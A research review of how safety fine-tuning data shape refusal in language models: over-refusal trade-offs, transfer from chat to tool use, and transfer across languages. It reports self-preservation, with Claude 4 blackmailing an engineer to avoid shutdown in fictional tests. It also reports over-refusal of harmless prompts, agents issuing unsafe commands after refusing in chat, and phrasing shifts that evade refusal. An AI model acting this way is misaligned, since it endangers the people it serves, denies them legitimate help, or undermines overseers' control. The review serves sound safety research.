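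In a regression over all the experiments, including the test language in the fine-tuning data added 8.9 points of accuracy. Going from one fine-tuning language to ten added about 3.6 points, holding constant whether the test language was included. These are rough averages over languages and tasks, and each added language came with thousands of examples, so they don't show how much 40 Swahili examples would help. They do suggest that a developer who cares about Swahili should spend part of the fine-tuning budget on Swahili examples.

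How much data a model needs may also depend on the training method. In experiments on answering questions from retrieved documents, *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that SFT did poorly with little data and improved substantially with more, while reinforcement learning was competitive with a limited amount. All the chat experiments above used SFT, so their plateaus may not apply to models trained more with reinforcement learning.

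## Refusal across phrasings, formats and settings in one language

Helpfulness examples all train a model to answer well, but refusal examples have to teach it which requests to refuse and which to answer, and it can learn this distinction wrongly. Experiments in English alone show how many refusal examples this takes and how well the distinction carries over when the form of a request changes, without the added difficulty of a language the model handles poorly.

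### The dose of refusals and its cost

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 general instructions with answers from the Alpaca dataset, plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they took questions that hired testers had used to provoke harmful answers from an earlier model, then used GPT-3.5 to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal.

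Without the safety examples, the researchers judged 44 of 50 of the model's answers to malicious instructions unsafe. Adding 100 safety examples (0.5% of the fine-tuning data) lowered the average harmfulness of the answers, and adding 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%) lowered it substantially. Results were similar for LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. None of these amounts measurably reduced general ability. On a test that compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, LLaMA 7B won 30% of comparisons without safety examples and 31% to 34% with them, a difference within the margin of error.

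The harmfulness scores came from a model trained on human ratings, and OpenAI's moderation classifier gave similar results. Both give averages, so we don't know what percentage of harmful requests LLaMA still answered after 500 examples. The number and share of safety examples also rose together.

With 2,000 safety examples, the largest number tested, LLaMA refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. With only 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 points, but over-refusal clearly grew with the number of safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples like those in XSTest. Adding harmless prompts with alarming words might therefore reduce over-refusal without reducing refusals of harmful ones, though the experiment did not test this.

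Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 refusals of requests in an unfamiliar phrasing. When the share of refusals in the data rose from 2% to 5%, unsafe answers fell from 24% to 0%, but over-refusal rose from 6% to 22%. Only the amount of ordinary conversation changed, from about 19,300 examples to about 7,500, so the share of refusals mattered here even with their number fixed. The test covered 50 harmful requests, and 0 unsafe answers out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

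If fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, a little safety data may be enough to restore them. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studies reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmless science and mathematics problems weakened its refusals. Mixing in a small amount of safety data, in which the model reasons about whether to help, was enough to restore them. Similarly, mixing in 1% of pretraining data prevented forgetting in Bethune and colleagues' experiments. With only 1,000 ordinary examples, though, even 50 safety examples would make up almost 5% of the training set.

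### Questions and instructions

Bianchi and colleagues also tested whether refusals carry over from one sentence form to another. Their original safety data consisted of questions, such as "What's the worst insult?", which they rewrote as instructions, such as one to compose a list of the worst insults. They trained models to refuse the questions, the instructions, or an equal mix of both, and tested them on harmful instructions.

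Training on refusals of questions made the model's answers to instructions less harmful, but the model still complied with unsafe instructions more often than a model trained on refusals of instructions. An equal mix of the two did about as well as refusals of instructions alone, although it contained half as many refused instructions.

Questions and instructions are very similar kinds of input. Here they shared a language and topics, and the model certainly understood both forms. Because transfer was still incomplete, a model that learns to refuse a request in one form does not automatically refuse a request with the same meaning in another. One possible cause is that the other 20,000 examples trained the model to carry out instructions. If refusals follow only questions, the form of a request becomes a clue to whether the model should refuse. Hanneke and Kpotufe's example with two features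 has the same structure, and in that example a few target examples are enough to show that the clue is misleading.

By that reasoning, a much smaller share of instructions might have worked as well as half. Bianchi and colleagues tested no shares between 0% and 50%, so their experiment doesn't show what share is needed to close the gap.

Transfer may also have been easier from instructions to questions. Models trained on refusals of instructions also gave less harmful answers to a separate test set of 100 questions. This comparison is loose because the test sets differ in content as well as form, but an asymmetry would fit the transfer exponent, which can be higher from questions to instructions than the reverse.

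Phrasing affected LLaMA's responses even before any refusal training. Bianchi and colleagues found that LLaMA fine-tuned only on Alpaca gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but complied when instructed to argue for the same claim. They made most of these prompt variants by adding a fixed phrase to the start of a prompt, so the results cover a narrow range of wordings.

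In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, the researchers sampled several answers to each unfamiliar harmful request and kept the best one. Safety improved markedly as the number of samples grew. They conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge, but that refusal training made them rely on superficial shortcuts. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the models can produce refusals to these requests, which helps explain why a few examples can elicit them. It doesn't show that the models recognise the harm, because a model that refuses 10% of the time at random would have an 88% chance of producing at least one refusal in 20 samples.

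### From chat to tool use

A larger shift occurs when a model works as an agent. An agent can use tools, such as functions that fetch a web page or make a payment, by writing structured commands that the surrounding software carries out. Chat-based refusal training teaches a model to write a sentence declining a request, but does not directly teach it to withhold a command.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared five models in chat and with tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to flag unsafe commands, such as those that requested protected patient data or left out a required approval. The table shows how often a model issued an unsafe command for a request it had refused in chat. The middle column averages over three kinds of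 system prompt, and the last two columns show two of them separately.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe command after a refusal in chat | With a neutral system prompt | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

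Refusal in chat was a poor predictor of behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen issued unsafe commands more than twice as often after a refusal. Command R's figure is low partly because it often didn't use tools. It used them for only 11% of harmful requests, always unsafely, and for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The versions for models with tools mentioned specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting and may explain part of the gap. Gupta and colleagues did not vary the training data either, so their results show that a gap exists but not how many examples would close it.

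*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters that could use a tool to fetch a web page. Before fine-tuning, most of the models fetched the page for the majority of harmful requests, and an average of 74.5% of answers after a fetch were harmful. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of these 160 examples mentioned a tool, so the training included no data from the target setting.

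In three models, refusal carried over to tool use. The rate at which they fetched a page for a harmful request fell by 61.5 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still used the tool for 95% to 99% of harmless requests. By comparison, adding a safety warning to the system prompt and making the tool's description more restrictive together lowered harmful fetches by an average of 14.2 points across six models.

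Results from the other four models weakened the case for this method. Llama-3.2-3B became less likely to fetch pages for harmless requests too, with a rate of 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced garbled, repetitive commands. Nawal and colleagues trained each model once, all with the same settings, so other settings might have made some of these runs succeed or the successful ones fail. Developers had already fine-tuned all seven models, so the 80 refusals probably strengthened an existing behaviour rather than creating one.

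A response can contain both a refusal and a harmful command. Before the extra training, 33.6% of the responses that fetched a page for a harmful request also contained a written refusal. An evaluation based only on the prose would count those responses as safe. Checking only the commands would also miss harmful responses. Mistral-7B rarely fetched a page for a harmful request, but when it did not fetch one, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time.

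When the researchers kept the sensitive topic and the web page but changed the task to a protective or educational one, six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time, so they were not reacting to the topic alone. This suggests that the purpose of a request affects whether a model uses a tool, although the rewritten requests also differ in wording, and the models could be responding to that.

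### Agent examples and the reasons in them

Anthropic encountered the gap between chat and tool use in a commercial model family. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. These tests are further from ordinary refusal than the tool experiments above, because no user asks for anything harmful. The model has a goal, finds an unethical way to achieve it and has to decide not to use it.

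Almost all of the data used to make Claude 4 harmless was chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the scarcity of data with tools was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. They also considered whether other training had accidentally rewarded it, but found that further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour and that better safety data reduced it substantially.

They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 further on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

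| Added fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Agent scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with ethical reasons in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of scenarios with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

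The training set in the second row had a very large amount of target data, about 10,000 scenarios similar to those in the tests. All of them showed the right behaviour, but training on them removed only a third of the problem. To get answers with reasons, the researchers added instructions about ethics to the system prompt while the model wrote the training answers, then deleted the instructions before training. The actions were equally good in both sets, but only the better set explained them.

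The last row shows transfer from chat to tool use with no agent scenarios in the added data. In these chats the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of agent scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated test of misbehaviour.

This transfer depended on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values that Claude should have. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misbehaviour to 1%, but without the rewriting it was 19%, barely better than with no added data. A developer who collected the same number of chats with merely acceptable answers could wrongly conclude that training on chats does not transfer to agents.

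Training on scenarios close to the test can also hide misbehavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so the gap may have other causes. The fine-tuning experiments on Sonnet 4 support the same concern, since the advice dataset, which was smaller and less similar to the test scenarios, gave the better result on the broad test.

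Chat data can be brought closer to the agent setting without creating agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement learning exercises built around harmful chat requests and added descriptions of tools the model never needed, along with more varied system prompts, but left the users' requests unchanged. Mixing these versions into the training made behaviour in the agent tests improve slightly but significantly faster. Because the tool descriptions and system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the tool descriptions contributed.

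All of these figures come from Anthropic's own models and tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results. They also warn that a 0% rate on their tests, which Opus 4.5 reached, does not rule out misbehaviour in situations the tests don't cover.

Other researchers have built target data for agents more directly. *AgentAlign* (2025) turns abstract patterns of harmful activity into instructions that simulated tools could carry out, and pairs harmful instructions with refusals and harmless ones with completed tasks. Without the completed tasks, a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing every task with tools. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make a plan, check its safety, and only then act or refuse. They trained on comparisons between whole sequences of actions instead of single answers. This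 reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50%, and performance on harmless tasks stayed the same or improved.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of such training can be enough. In chat, the harm is in the text the model produces, so a model can learn to recognise it. An agent can do harm with an ordinary-looking action, such as deleting a file, if the user never authorised it, and the model's input may not show whether the user did. The paper reports that models trained to defend against misuse pick up surface patterns and perform worse on long tasks, even when no threat is present. It recommends software outside the model that restricts each agent to the permissions it needs.

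The argument is strong for actions whose harm depends on a permission that isn't visible to the model. It explains less about the failures that Gupta and colleagues found, because the models had refused the matching requests in chat and so had enough information to recognise a problem. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results, in which better training data nearly eliminated blackmail, because the model had enough information in those tests to recognise that blackmail was wrong. External limits on permissions would still help in both cases, since they do not rely on the model's judgment.

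### Safety training that explains its rules

Anthropic's results suggest that training examples are more effective when they include reasons. OpenAI had already built a training method around a similar idea. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how it taught its reasoning models, beginning with o1, the text of its safety rules. In ordinary refusal training, a model must infer the rules from many labelled examples. According to OpenAI, this uses data inefficiently and produces poorly placed boundaries between refusing and answering.

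The developers start with a model trained only to be helpful. They put the relevant safety rules into its system prompt, have it reason about requests and answer them, and keep the good results. They then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward good use of the rules, as scored by a second model that is given the rules.

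If a model has learned a rule and applies it through reasoning, a new kind of input should matter less, because the same rule applies once the model understands the request. In one example from OpenAI, a user wrote a request in a simple letter cipher, and o1 decoded it in its chain of thought, recalled the policy and refused. We can't tell from one example whether o1's training had already included encoded requests, but OpenAI also reports strong generalisation to safety situations unlike those in training.

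On its tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. By contrast, adding ordinary refusals, as Bianchi and colleagues did, improved refusal of harmful requests but made harmless ones less likely to be answered. However, GPT-4o does not reason at length before it answers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of learning the rules from the effect of reasoning longer.

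Kutasov and colleagues tested explanation through documents instead of example conversations. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, written in the style of pretraining text, and then on a general set of chats. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not cover the test situations. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. When the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers, the model learned their facts less well. They suggest that models usually acquire knowledge from documents and learn from chats mainly how to use it.

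Explaining rules works better for some models than for others. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* tested open models that reason less well than o1. Long, explicit safety codes consistently made these models less helpful but only sometimes made them harmless. Short codes combined with example cases led to safer behaviour that carried over better to new situations. Weaker models seem to need examples of how to apply a rule to a particular request.

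The pretrained model also sets a limit. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied smaller open models that learned deliberative alignment by imitating the reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models remained less safe than whichever larger model they imitated, and researchers could trace some of their unsafe behaviour to the pretrained model.

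## Refusal across languages: fine-tuning experiments

To refuse a harmful request in Swahili, a model that learned to refuse in English has to recognise the harm in a language it may understand poorly. Experiments have given conflicting results on how often this works without any Swahili refusals in the training data. The strongest results for zero-shot transfer come from a related task, in which a model learns to avoid toxic language.

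### Toxic language in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English examples. Each example had the opening of a text, a harmless continuation to prefer and a toxic one to reject. They then gave the models openings that tend to draw out toxic text, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The table shows the share of openings for which an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 continuations toxic, averaged over the languages.

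| Model | Parameters trained | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% |

Toxicity fell by more than half in every model, including the two Llama models, whose pretraining text was mostly English. Li and colleagues think the four larger models improved less because training adjusted so few of their parameters. The continuations also became less fluent, and most larger models produced less varied ones. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages hardly changed.

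To explain the transfer, the researchers looked for the neurons in mGPT that produce toxic text. A neuron responds to some pattern in the text and, when active, makes certain words more likely. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from the model's internal activations. From mGPT's 196,608 neurons, they then picked the 100 whose output best matched what the classifier had learned. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English openings. Some of the 36 made related words more likely in many languages at once, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish, Italian and Russian.

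When Li and colleagues directly lowered the activity of these 36 neurons, average toxicity over the 17 languages dropped from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO on English also made these neurons less active in all the languages. English training therefore seems to have reduced mGPT's toxicity in other languages by suppressing neurons that the languages share.

The effect still varied by language, and Li and colleagues found a way to predict where it would be weak. They took 200 toxic prompts with translations and tested how often mGPT's internal representation of a translated prompt was closest to that of its English counterpart. The more often this bilingual sentence retrieval succeeded in a language, the more toxicity fell there after English training. The correlation was 0.73, though with so few languages the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Hindi, Korean,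 Arabic and Czech improved least and also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so retrieval may partly reflect pretraining exposure. The test is still useful to developers because it requires only a couple of hundred translated prompts and no refusals.

Training a model to avoid toxic text is easier than training it to refuse harmful requests. Toxic text often has a recognisable vocabulary, while instructions for fraud may contain only ordinary words. A model can also become less toxic by writing something bland or incoherent, whereas refusal requires identifying what the user wants. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies, in which safeguards against malicious instructions transferred poorly.

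### RefusEU: refusal in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested refusal directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers six languages they class as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). All twelve have far more text online than Hausa or Igbo. Language models wrote the harmful requests in each language. The training set has 2,889 requests per language, each with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to reject. The test set has another 1,400 requests per language, spread evenly over 14 kinds of harm.

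The researchers started from versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters that no longer refused. Other developers had removed the refusal direction from these models, that is, the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues then applied DPO with four selections of the data. Two guard models judged the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided where they disagreed. These are the average unsafe-answer rates:

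| Training data | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

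Training on English alone removed most of the unsafe answers in every language. But the 70B model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak after English-only training, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after balanced training.

The balanced set was 12 times as large as the English one, so the two runs differ in the amount of data as well as in language. Each run made three passes over its data, and the published settings imply roughly 180 updates to the 70B model with English only and about 2,170 with all 12 languages. The high-resource set helps to separate the effect of language from that of quantity. Going from English to six high-resource languages multiplied the data by six and lowered the 70B model's rate in the low-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding the low-resource languages then only doubled the data but lowered the rate to 0.8%. This suggests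 that examples in the target languages mattered more than the amount of data, at least for the large model.

The 8B model had the opposite result. In the low-resource languages, it gave almost twice as many unsafe answers after balanced training as after English-only training. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced data gave the lowest rates for both models, but this is not true of the 8B model in their own averages. Over all 12 languages, it answered 3.5% of harmful requests unsafely after balanced training, 2.5% after English-only training and 2.1% after training on everything except English. Their conclusion that English alone is not enough therefore depends on the 70B model's results.

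In another set of runs with the 8B model, the training sets were all the same size, each with 2,889 examples in a single language. The table compares training on the test language with training on English.

| Test language | Trained on the test language | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 3.4% |
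| Latvian | 8.1% | 6.2% |

English examples did better than the same number of target-language examples in four of the six languages. Transfer from the other languages to English was far worse. The model trained on Latvian answered 35% of harmful English requests unsafely, and the model trained on Lithuanian answered 26.6% unsafely. Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent allows for such asymmetry, which helps developers here because they usually have English data and want refusals in languages such as Latvian.

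### What the low rates of the small model hide

After English-only training, the 8B model replied in the language of the request only about half of the time in the low-resource languages, and 23% of the time in Slovak. After balanced training, it did so about 70% of the time. The model may have been safer after English-only training partly because it switched languages and then refused as it would in English. Its low unsafe-answer rate therefore doesn't mean that it gave Latvian users proper refusals. The 70B model nearly always replied in the language of the request, so it could not benefit from such a switch.

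Missing target-language data can't fully explain the switching, however. The 8B model trained only on German replied in German to just 17% of German requests, although every refusal in its training data was in German. The training itself, or the altered model it started from, must have contributed.

The small model was also weak in the low-resource languages before refusal training. A model judge scored its answers to simple tasks in those languages 2.05 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.15 for the 70B model. Some of its harmless answers may therefore be safe by accident, in *RedVox*'s sense. RefusEU's training set contains no harmless requests either, and the unsafe-answer rates do not measure any over-refusal this may cause.

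Small differences between the rates are weak evidence. For the original Llama 8B, with its refusals intact, the paper gives an unsafe-answer rate in Polish of 2.25% in one table and 13.21% in another. In the table of averages, no two training selections for the 8B model differ by that much.

Meta had safety-trained both models before other developers removed the refusal direction, so the DPO runs may have restored an old behaviour rather than taught a new one. Restoring refusals can take very little data, as *Self-Jailbreaking* found for reasoning models. This seems more likely for the 70B model, because the original Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals in the training data, so the altered model was trained to imitate its own earlier version. But relearning can't explain everything. The original 8B model answered 18.5% of harmful requests unsafely in the low-resource languages, while the altered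 8B model answered only 3.3% unsafely after training on English alone. The test requests came from the same generator as the training requests, which surely helped.

### Harms that belong to one culture

RefusEU has the same categories of harm in every language. Real users also send requests whose harm depends on local history or customs, and a translated English dataset may contain nothing similar. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers to write harmful prompts and label each as global (harmful anywhere) or local. One local example, in Filipino, is a question about why the Badjao should not be educated. Recognizing the harm requires knowing that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out.

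The training experiments used six languages (English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic) and an early version of Aya 23 8B. To get enough examples, the researchers took 100 of the human-written prompts per language, had a language model rephrase them many times, and collected pairs of answers with a preference from GPT-4. They tested three proportions of safety data:

| Share of safety data | Safety examples | General examples |
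|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60,000 |
| 15% | 5,457 | 30,000 |
| 100% | 5,457 | 0 |

These are shares of safety data in all six languages together, so they can't show how many Hindi refusals a model needs in its training data to refuse in Hindi. At all three shares, applying DPO directly to the starting model left the rate of harmful answers 8 to 10 percentage points higher than applying SFT and then DPO.

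With the 15% mixture, SFT cut harmful answers by 56.6% relative to the starting model, and SFT followed by DPO cut them by 54.7%. Helpfulness did not suffer, as GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained with both to the starting model's in 71% of comparisons on general requests. On the human-written prompts, harmful answers fell most in Arabic (79.0%) and Hindi (72.4%) and least in French (32.1%). Aakanksha and colleagues suspect that languages with little data in the original training gain most, though they did not test this.

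They then trained models on only global harms, only local harms, or both. The figures are for SFT followed by DPO, again with 15% safety data:

| Safety examples | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

The starting model's rates were about 26% and 36%, so refusal transferred well in both directions. Surprisingly, training on examples of local harm reduced global harm more than training on examples of global harm did. With SFT alone the difference was much smaller: local examples lowered the global rate to 11.0%, and global examples lowered it to 12.7%. Nobody has explained the result. Perhaps a model learns to detect intent when the harm in its training prompts is less obvious, whereas with explicit prompts it can rely on alarming words. The experiment doesn't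 isolate that cause, but if the explanation is right, a developer with a small budget should spend it on examples of less obvious harm.

GPT-4 also missed many harmful answers. Native speakers judged a sample of the same answers and rated 56.7% of the starting model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 rated 30.8% harmful. For the model trained with SFT and DPO, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. Training reduced the harmful share by a similar proportion under both sets of ratings (46% and 53%), but native speakers still rated nearly a third of the trained model's answers harmful.

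### Languages the model barely knows

The languages discussed so far were all fairly well represented in pretraining. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) included rarer ones in *The Language Barrier*. They translated a dataset of human preferences about safe and helpful answers into nine languages and trained Llama 2 7B on the translations and the English original together. Five of the ten languages were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu), a far larger share of low-resource languages than most developers could include.

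They left out irrelevant answers and counted what percentage of the rest was harmful:

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B without fine-tuning | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After SFT in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning in ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

SFT lowered the rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the others. The version with reinforcement learning lowered it by only 2.4 points in the low-resource languages.

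This count excludes most answers in the low-resource languages, because only 24.8% of the untrained model's answers there were relevant to the request, and 28.2% after SFT. Multiplying these shares by the harmful rates in the table shows that roughly 20% of all low-resource prompts got a harmful answer both before and after training. The harmful rate fell because more answers were relevant and harmless, not because fewer were harmful.

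Shen and colleagues also trained the model on one language at a time. SFT in a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and SFT in a low-resource language helped in neither group. They conclude that the obstacle lies in pretraining. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, also reports that several studies name pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck. This corresponds to a large λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

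Poor translation could also explain the weak results in the low-resource languages. The same fairly small translation model produced the training data, the test prompts and the English versions of the answers that GPT-4 judged. If it translated Kamba badly, the fine-tuning data were partly nonsense, and even a model proficient in Kamba might have learned little from them. Meta's chat version lowered the harmful rate in the low-resource languages by 23 points, more than twice as much as SFT in those languages did, though Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data contained. Better or more safety training may therefore help even where the model is weak in the language.

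Krasnodębska and colleagues' results with Latvian and Shen and colleagues' with Hausa are compatible if pretraining limits how well refusal can transfer to a language. Llama 3.1 learned enough Latvian for English refusals to carry over in large part, while Llama 2 learned so little Hausa that even training on refusals written in Hausa had little effect. Comparing two models from different years, with different training methods, doesn't prove this explanation, but it fits the experiments on helpfulness, where Llama 2's Icelandic answers were nonsense whatever the fine-tuning mixture.

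### Using the model's own English refusals

If a model already refuses well in English and understands the target language, a developer can try to train it directly to apply its English refusal behavior in that language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, receives a harmful request in Bengali, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The other copy, the student, receives only the Bengali request. Training adjusts the student until its probabilities for each next word resemble the teacher's, with extra weight on words where the teacher is confident and the student's probabilities differ. The developer needs translated requests but no written refusals in any language.

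Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in those four languages and six others, including Swahili and Javanese. The rates below show how often Llama 3 8B gave unsafe or invalid answers, such as gibberish, on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in many languages.

| Training | Bengali (included) | Javanese (left out) | Swahili (left out) | Average of ten languages |
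|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 39.4% | 69.5% | 21.2% |
| SFT | 1.6% | 6.4% | 50.8% | 8.5% |
| DPO | 1.6% | 6.7% | 53.3% | 8.4% |
| Self-distillation on the teacher's answers | 0.6% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Self-distillation on the student's answers | 2.2% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

With ordinary SFT and DPO, refusal transferred to Javanese but hardly to Swahili. With self-distillation, it transferred to both, so the weak transfer to Swahili was not due to a lack of Swahili examples. Llama 3 was evidently able to refuse in Swahili, but whether it did depended on the training method.

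The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the SFT run damaged the model. Its accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48% to 18%, whereas self-distillation left it unchanged or nearly so. A gentler SFT run might have transferred better or worse. The results also depended heavily on the teacher's prompt. The average rate was 7.0% with only the English request, 8.0% with only the instruction to reason, and 2.0% with both. When the researchers instead showed the teacher a finished refusal, the rate was 11.6% and the knowledge score fell to 19%. They suspect that the student learned a shortcut.

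The approach had limited success with Qwen3 8B in Swahili, where the combined rate of invalid and unsafe answers fell only from 94.9% to 63.8%. Of that 63.8%, 57.1 points were invalid answers and 6.7 were unsafe. According to Qin and colleagues, the model's English reasoning about these requests was safe, and it failed only when it had to write the reply in Swahili. Its users would mostly get gibberish rather than harmful advice, which is safer but doesn't help someone with an ordinary question.

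Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, also found transfer to languages that the safety data left out. They trained only the parts of Gemma 2 9B that carry refusal in English, some of which other languages share. They used translated refusals in every language but one, then tested the model on the omitted language. Across five languages omitted this way, the average unsafe-answer rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. The model was fairly safe at the start, so the test provides little evidence about languages where it fails badly. Neuwinger and colleagues likewise kept 16 languages out of the SFT and DPO data in their much larger corpus to test such transfer.

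### When helpfulness data weaken refusal

A developer who wants a better Swahili assistant will usually collect helpful answers in Swahili, which are easier to find than refusals. These data can undo refusal. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* fine-tuned two models on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary requests and answers in one target language at a time. It compared this with SFT on 2,000 English safety examples, which Bianchi and colleagues had published, and with mixed SFT on both. With Gemma 3 27B as the judge, the unsafe-answer rates in the target language were:

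| Model and language | Original | Target-language helpfulness data | Mixed SFT | English safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 37.8% | 57.9% | 37.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 42.8% | 50.0% | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 55.9% | 58.5% | 42.6% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Telugu | 47.4% | 49.3% | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, Korean | 10.7% | 44.6% | 11.4% | 6.6% |
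| Qwen3 8B, Bengali | 32.0% | 36.8% | 34.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, Swahili | 72.9% | 73.4% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, Telugu | 50.0% | 52.8% | 52.1% | 51.2% |

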